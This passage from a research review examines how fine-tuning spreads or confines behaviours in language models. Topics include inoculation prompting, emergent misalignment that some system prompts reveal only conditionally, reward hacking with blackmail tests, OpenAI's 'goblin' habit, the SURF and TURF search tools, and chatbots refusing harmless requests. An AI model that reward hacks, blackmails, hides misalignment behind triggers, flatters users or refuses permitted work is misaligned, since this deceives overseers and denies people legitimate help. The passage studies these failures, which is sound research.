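
They still think that inoculation, when it works well, works mainly by acting on the unwanted trait, though their experiments used small models and one run per result. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports this view. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that brought out the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Adding a placebo prompt to Jose and Stastny's experiment would help show how much of their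 result depended on the prompt's meaning.

### What the inoculation prompt leaves behind

In the table, B almost never shows the inoculated behaviour without the prompt and almost always shows it with the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1. They trained it on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the model answered questions about itself with details from Adolf Hitler's life. All 90 asked for the same unusual answer format. The trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a test question asked for that format.

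Repeating the training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing prevented or nearly prevented the behaviour in most runs. But when the same prompt appeared at test, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. In some runs, the behaviour also returned with prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt, or that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect of these prompts varied greatly between runs.

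GPT-4.1 was trained to write insecure code under a prompt that called it malicious and evil. The resulting models gave misaligned answers when a system prompt asked for a truth-seeking AI, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not. A safety tester would have little reason to suspect such a prompt, because it looks harmless.

Reinforcement learning might leave less of this hidden behaviour, because the model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues tested part of this idea with supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under its inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect when GPT-4.1 had written the answers. In another test, training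 on written reasoning along with the answers also reduced misalignment. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not clearly reduce its misalignment.

These results make it plausible that inoculation during reinforcement learning hides less misalignment than inoculation during supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They note that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment from inoculation during reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't show how the models would have behaved with it.

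### Why documents with the same message failed

A prompt can protect a model only if the developer controls the training. Jose and Stastny also tried to change what the model had learned about reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. They produced roughly 56,000 synthetic documents, including invented magazine articles, that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary texts, then ran the same reinforcement learning on the faulty coding problems.

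The model seemed to accept the message. It described reward hacking more favourably, kept this view when an opponent argued against it, and judged its own hacked answers more leniently. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. The table gives average scores, excluding the blackmail test.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
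|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The document-trained model's score rose only to 0.334 when the loopholes were closed, so reinforcement learning in general does not explain most of the increase. With the blackmail test included, the four document-trained runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the five ordinary reward-hacking runs. The blackmail test needs separate treatment because training on the documents had already raised misconduct on it from almost zero to about 90% before any reinforcement learning.

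Jose and Stastny's explanation is that ordinary pretraining had already linked reward hacking to bad conduct. The documents changed the model's statements about hacking without breaking this link, and may have strengthened it. Adding an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning still reduced misalignment in the document-trained model, although one of the prompts worked unreliably.

To test whether documents can affect later generalisation, the researchers wrote another 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor reward hacking had this effect alone. These documents created a new link between reward hacking and another trait, although the earlier ones had failed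 to remove an existing link.

That contrast is suggestive, but the newness of the link was not the only difference between the two sets of documents. The main experiment also used only 200 million tokens of text, a tiny amount compared with a model's pretraining data, and a larger or more specific collection might have worked. The practical lesson for measurement is that a model's stated attitude to a behaviour did not predict how training on that behaviour would change the model.

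### When misalignment seems to go away

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from one topic and task at a time. Almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts, even when the task differed from the one that had caused the misalignment. The improvement spread widely across tasks, although the misalignment had spread unevenly. Because the result is an average over broad prompts, it doesn't show whether the misaligned behaviour was narrowed or suppressed.

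*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for more caution about such quick recoveries. A few good examples initially seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers had removed these differences while keeping the content, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

A model may also pass the usual tests but remain misaligned in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. With a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, they still occurred 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. This result is closer to strong suppression than to concealment, because the second stage removed most of the misalignment in both contexts.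 The models trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data are a better example of concealment, because they gave misaligned answers far more often with this system prompt.

The clearest sign of this problem after reinforcement learning comes from work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as described by Dubiński and colleagues. They gave models that had learned to reward hack a further round of RLHF on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks more independently. The linear model predicts this result, because the safety training provided contrast experience only in chat-like contexts.

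### Narrowing that nobody wanted

Training can also confine a skill to the context where it earned reward. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, presented at ICLR 2026, used identical questions with two formatting tags. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to give a model a mixture of policies that each behaved differently depending on the context. They then applied reinforcement learning under one tag, and performance under the other fell to zero.

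Training can narrow a model's behaviour just by selecting between policies it already has. Suppose, as an invented example, that one policy answers correctly only under tag A and another only under tag B, and the model follows each half the time. It then answers 50% of questions correctly under either tag. If training rewards correct answers under A, and each update multiplies a policy's probability by exp(reward) before rescaling, the odds in favour of the first policy grow by a factor of $e$ per update. After five updates, the model follows the first policy 99% of the time, so its accuracy is 99% under A and 1% under B, although neither policy has changed.

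This narrows the behaviour without contrast experience, because the model never sees an unrewarded answer under B. A designer would want the opposite, since the questions are the same and the skill would have been just as useful under B. The researchers had to plant the policies, and they say their simple construction may not closely resemble failures that arise naturally. The experiment shows that selection can narrow a behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

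### Competing explanations for broad effects

Selection could also explain emergent misalignment. A pretrained model was trained on text by many kinds of people and can imitate them. If insecure code is more typical of a malicious character than of a helpful one, training on such code would make the malicious character more likely, and that character would also give harmful medical advice. On this account, an inoculation prompt works because it provides another reason for the behaviour, so training changes the character less.

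According to Askin and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that harmful fine-tuning makes a model generally misaligned more easily than it makes the model harmful only on the training topic. A rule such as "give harmful advice only about medicine" has to include an exception for everything else, and training only on medical questions doesn't reward the model for learning that exception.

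Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning rate during training. They fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some in which the rate repeatedly rose and fell. They sought a run that learned the bad advice at least as well as another run but was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. The largest difference in misalignment between such runs shrank as they added test questions, so they found no convincing case.

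In most of the other model and dataset combinations, broad misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. A less misaligned model may simply have learned less of the bad behaviour, so comparisons need something like the matched memorisation used in the Generalization Spectrum.

This search fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, but it doesn't show that narrower solutions are rare. The search changed the learning schedule but not the data, so every run lacked contrast experience. In Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe experiment, the data also included harmless recipes, and the misalignment appeared only in response to prompts about fish or the sea.

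Both explanations may be true. The general solution may be easy to learn because the model learns it by selecting a character it can already imitate. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary what the model knew before the narrow training. Askin and colleagues did something close to this with a small model they pretrained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned. They trained the model to give the other answer in every context, then retrained it to give the misaligned answer in a single context.

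The misaligned answers spread more widely for tasks the model had learned well beforehand. For a hard task, they spread further if the pretraining data had contained more of them. This supports the view that narrow training draws on behaviour already present in the model. But the first result comes from six tasks, and the labels carry no meaning, so the experiment can't show that a malicious character learned from human text behaves in the same way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found weaker evidence in real language models. On two larger sets of questions, misaligned models' scores correlated with those of the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, but the average correlation was only about 0.3.

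In their study, narrow fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal representations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike when the representations had overlapped more before training, which fits the linear model's account of overlap. Shared representations could explain how the change reaches new contexts, whether training selects an existing character or builds a new general rule.

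## Observation of released chatbots

Unlike researchers who train their own models, outsiders who study a released chatbot usually don't know which behaviour was rewarded or in which contexts, because developers keep most of their training data and rewards private. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a partial exception. It traces ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward meant for one optional personality.

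### Goblins in the Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot. In the system prompt for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and it trained its models with a reward that encouraged this style. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words often appeared in metaphors.

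The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, a later model. OpenAI then found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Per response, the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in all others:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Some of this difference probably has causes other than reward. The prompt encourages odd language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more often about fantasy games, where mentioning a goblin makes sense.

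For the same training task, OpenAI compared the reward scores of answers with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Training should strengthen a habit that correlates with reward in this way. But answers with goblins may also be more playful in other respects, so the comparison doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again would test that.

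OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the prompt. If, to take an invented example, mentions tripled in both contexts, from 3.9% to 11.7% of Nerdy answers and from 0.05% to 0.15% of others, the spread ratio would be only about 0.01, because almost all the additional goblins would be in Nerdy answers. On the log-odds scale, however, the rise without the prompt would be 93% as large as the rise with it, which shows how much the model's ordinary answers would have changed.

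An equal proportional rise also leaves the ratio between the two contexts unchanged. In the example, Nerdy answers contain goblins 78 times as often as answers in the other context, both before and after training. The concentration in Nerdy must therefore have come largely from something else, such as the wording of the prompt or an earlier stage of training.

OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other contexts. This is the most likely explanation, but the company does not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. Another reward or a set of training examples that favoured creature words could have raised both rates.

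### Reuse of the model's own answers

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A reward for playful style strengthens some answers that contain creature words, so the model uses those words more often. Developers then include some of the model's answers in the data for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words more common still. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

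Reusing a model's answers as training data can widen a behaviour, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate an answer regardless of why it earned reward. If an answer that mentions goblins was written under the Nerdy prompt but enters the data without that prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers. OpenAI does not report whether its data contained such examples.

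The loop can also carry a habit from one model to the next. If reward triples the rate of a word in one model and the next model starts by imitating its answers, a second tripling gives nine times the original rate. The creature words in GPT-5.5's data are evidence that this happened, but they don't show how much of the increase came from the earlier model. Measuring that would require repeating the training without those examples, which only OpenAI could do.

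### Which remedies narrowed the habit

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. This could have happened without any change in the model. If responses that would have used Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins at the same rate as other responses, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%, even with the rate in every other context unchanged. The drop is therefore not evidence that the behaviour narrowed or was suppressed.

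GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy answers. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The two models differ in many ways and people may have used them for different tasks, so the Nerdy reward may not account for the whole rise.

OpenAI employees also noticed the goblins when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the question, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* notes that the published Codex instructions contain this rule more than once.

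If GPT-5.5 follows the instruction exactly, creature words will appear in Codex only where they are relevant. But the instruction does not change the model's parameters, so a tester who examined GPT-5.5 only with the instruction in place could miss a habit that would still appear in other software built on the same model. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction from Codex for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

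The two changes to training are the remedies most likely to last. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. It made both changes together, so their separate effects are unclear. The filter could also have suppressed creature words everywhere if it removed relevant uses along with irrelevant ones. OpenAI's finding about frogs suggests that it distinguished between words, but not necessarily between relevant and irrelevant uses of the same word.

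OpenAI's account gives no rates for models trained after these changes. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review dated 1 October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues found few comparable measurements of such habits in the newest models from any developer. They mention a September note in which OpenAI illustrated improvements in the wording of GPT-6 Sol and Luna with selected examples but gave no rate across tasks.

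Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share that contain it where a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. If a remedy narrows the habit, the second share should fall faster than the first, whereas suppression should lower both in the same proportion.

Outsiders would struggle to collect such figures because the habit rarely appears in any one conversation. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of tests on GPT models, with and without the Codex prompt. The tests largely failed to produce mentions of goblins in simple chats. If a word appears in one answer in 1,000, a test of 100 answers will miss it about 90% of the time.

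More direct questions can measure something else, since "goblin" is a good answer to a request for a creature beginning with G. When the same tests asked for one in a single word, without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in five of ten attempts. GPT-5 never did, and neither did GPT-5.1, although OpenAI first measured the rise at GPT-5.1's launch.

Training a chatbot to adopt a different tone can also affect its accuracy. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not drop. Similarly, in 2025, OpenAI's usual evaluations did not detect that an update to GPT-4o had made the model too ready to validate users.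 OpenAI restored the earlier behaviour by withdrawing the update, so the case does not show whether further training could have narrowed this behaviour.

### Searching for misplaced behaviour

OpenAI started counting mentions of goblins because people had already noticed them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool that searches for misplaced behaviours automatically. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. The examples in a set may also share an accidental feature, such as formal wording, and the model can learn to show the behaviour whenever that feature appears.

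SURF starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of features a prompt could have. Each round then works as follows:

1. The program picks up to five features, such as "mentions physics" and "asks for a yes-or-no answer", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
2. The chatbot under test answers the prompt.
3. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100, with scores above 70 reserved for clear failures.
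4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives their features more weight in the next round.

A feature's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it. If a feature occurs in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70, its weight is 240. A feature that occurs only in the prompt that scored 90 has a weight of 90, so the program is almost three times as likely to pick the first feature.

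With the typical settings, each search tries 360 prompts per round and the researchers run 15 searches in parallel, so ten rounds try 54,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of the final 75 outputs that showed each failure: writing code when nobody needed it, contradicting a user who was right, and refusing a harmless request.

| Model | Needless code | Wrong rebuttal | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
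| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

These percentages come from prompts that the search selected because they caused failures, so they do not measure failure rates in ordinary use. A model that failed on one in 720 of the 54,000 prompts would produce 75 failures, enough to fill the whole list and score 100%. Low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 scored zero for needless code, but Murray and colleagues show that it wrote a Python program in response to a SURF prompt made up of casual remarks about what to do in different weather.

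The failures SURF finds are usually repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, rephrased each prompt 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. Apart from the searches for misplaced mathematics, which found little, average failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent, and rephrasing lowered them only slightly.

Small changes in wording did matter in one case. Haiku 4.5 answered no in all 20 attempts when asked "Is 2+5=7?" and every time when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". A person would regard the last two as the same question. A researcher who used one as the rewarded context and the other as a near context could get almost any spread ratio, depending on which phrase training happened to favour.

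Most of these tests used no system prompt. When Murray and colleagues added the long prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. Results without a system prompt may therefore overstate how often Claude app users encounter these failures.

### Tracing the behaviour to training data

Finding the cause requires access to the training data, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released all of that data. A second tool, TURF, compares a bad answer with about 940,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It identifies what the bad answer does, finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to it, and counts how often each feature of the user's prompt appears in the prompts paired with those responses. The most frequent feature is the suspected trigger.

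In one case, Tülu 3 wrote code that nobody had asked for when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF found formal vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 most similar responses. One such word, "elucidate", appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single set of coding problems.

A high count does not prove that a feature caused the behaviour. TURF does not adjust for how common a feature is, so one in half of all training prompts would get about 500 hits even if it was unrelated to the response. The stronger evidence comes from changing the data and retraining the model.

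Murray and colleagues examined Tülu 3's tendency to reject true facts. The model's training data included about 11,000 prompts that taught it to challenge users' mistakes. Around 250 asked about inventions credited to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was that he did not. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

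Removing some of the false-invention examples made the model reject fewer true facts, as did adding examples in which it accepted true facts. The added examples provide contrast experience because they use the same kind of question but call for the opposite response. The models still rejected more than 90% of false facts in every case, so the changes had not merely suppressed rebuttals. Removing the entire set of 11,000 prompts also lowered the background rate of rebuttals, which means that a behaviour's scope can depend on other parts of the training data. Each result came from a separately trained model, so the experiment shows how to prevent the unwanted rebuttals but not how an existing model would lose them.

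Tülu 3 also rejected true facts less often when other text came before the question. This was true even when that text included earlier exchanges in which the model rejected false claims. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the behaviour for short, isolated questions, so a test that used only long conversations would underestimate how often it occurs.

Tülu 3 also tended to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples had this pattern, and the phrase occurred in 93% of the responses to problems laid out in two numbered parts. When the researchers removed the phrase from every example, the trained model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model used it at intermediate rates, so it roughly matched the phrase's frequency in its training data.

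A chatbot can over-generalise a behaviour it learned from little data. Tülu 3 learned from just 220 prompts to say that Ai2 had created it, but it sometimes also said that Ai2 had created other companies' models.

### What reinforcement learning did to these habits

Tülu 3 could not run Python, but it sometimes wrote a program and made up the output. This habit survived reinforcement learning, even though it led to wrong answers. In one set of maths examples, 65% of the responses used sympy, a Python package for algebra. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, appeared in 23% of the prompts in that set, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets.

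Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the output it made up for its sympy code was often wrong. This happened even in the final model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems whose answers were checked automatically.

One possible reason is that an invented output earns full reward when it leads to the right answer. The model may also have seen too few problems with LaTeX during reinforcement learning to learn that the habit reduced its reward on them. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

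The researchers followed three other habits through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning: short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, Python code without an introduction, and a particular style of maths solution when the problem had an elaborate framing. Later training sometimes weakened these habits and sometimes strengthened them, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no simple way to predict the changes.

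The measure was the rate of a habit with its trigger minus the rate without it. A smaller difference could mean that the habit had become rarer with the trigger or more common without it, so the difference alone can't show whether reinforcement learning had narrowed the habit. Still, few other results cover successive stages of a released model's training.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of this problem. It includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, along with unsafe requests that a model should refuse.

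SURF found newer examples of chatbots refusing harmless requests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help write a PHP function for buying vouchers and warned that the request was "extremely dangerous and likely illegal", apparently because it involved invoices and payments. GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate request for teaching material about the Holocaust. Murray and colleagues could not trace these refusals to specific training examples because the training data are private. For Tülu 3, however, they found several training examples in which the assistant refused to give technical details of the iPhone 13. The trained model refused to answer a range of harmless questions about the phone.

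Four of the six commercial models in the table scored 100% for needless refusals, while Opus 4.5 scored 1%. Opus 4.5 may refuse fewer harmless requests, or the search may have missed the prompts that trigger its needless refusals. Murray and colleagues also used Opus 4.5 as a judge, and it may have judged its own answers more leniently. Since scores within the same generation of models ranged from 1% to 100%, these results don't show whether needless refusals are becoming less common over time.

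A fall in refusals of harmless requests is an improvement only if the model still refuses harmful ones. For example, an old model might refuse 10% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones, and its successor 1% and 60%. Refusals of harmless requests have fallen tenfold and refusals of harmful requests by less than half, so the behaviour has narrowed in relative terms. But the new model answers 40% of harmful requests, up from 1%. On the log-odds scale, refusals of harmful requests have fallen by 4.2 and refusals of harmless requests by only 2.4.

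Murray and colleagues looked for refusals of harmless requests but did not report how often the same models refused harmful ones. Their experiment on true and false facts measured rebuttals of both, so it provides better evidence about scope. Refusal rates in a developer's system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, should likewise be compared for harmless and harmful requests, using the same model and system prompt.

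Comparing generations also requires using the same test each time. Wu and colleagues report one such comparison from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, which rates sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores meaning less unwarranted praise and agreement. In about 4,000 automated investigations per model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. The scores alone don't show whether Opus 5.5 also gives less praise when praise is deserved.

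A chatbot's developer can change the underlying model without changing its name. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated fewer tool calls. Anyone who tested it on harmless requests before the replacement and on harmful ones afterwards would have combined results from two different models.
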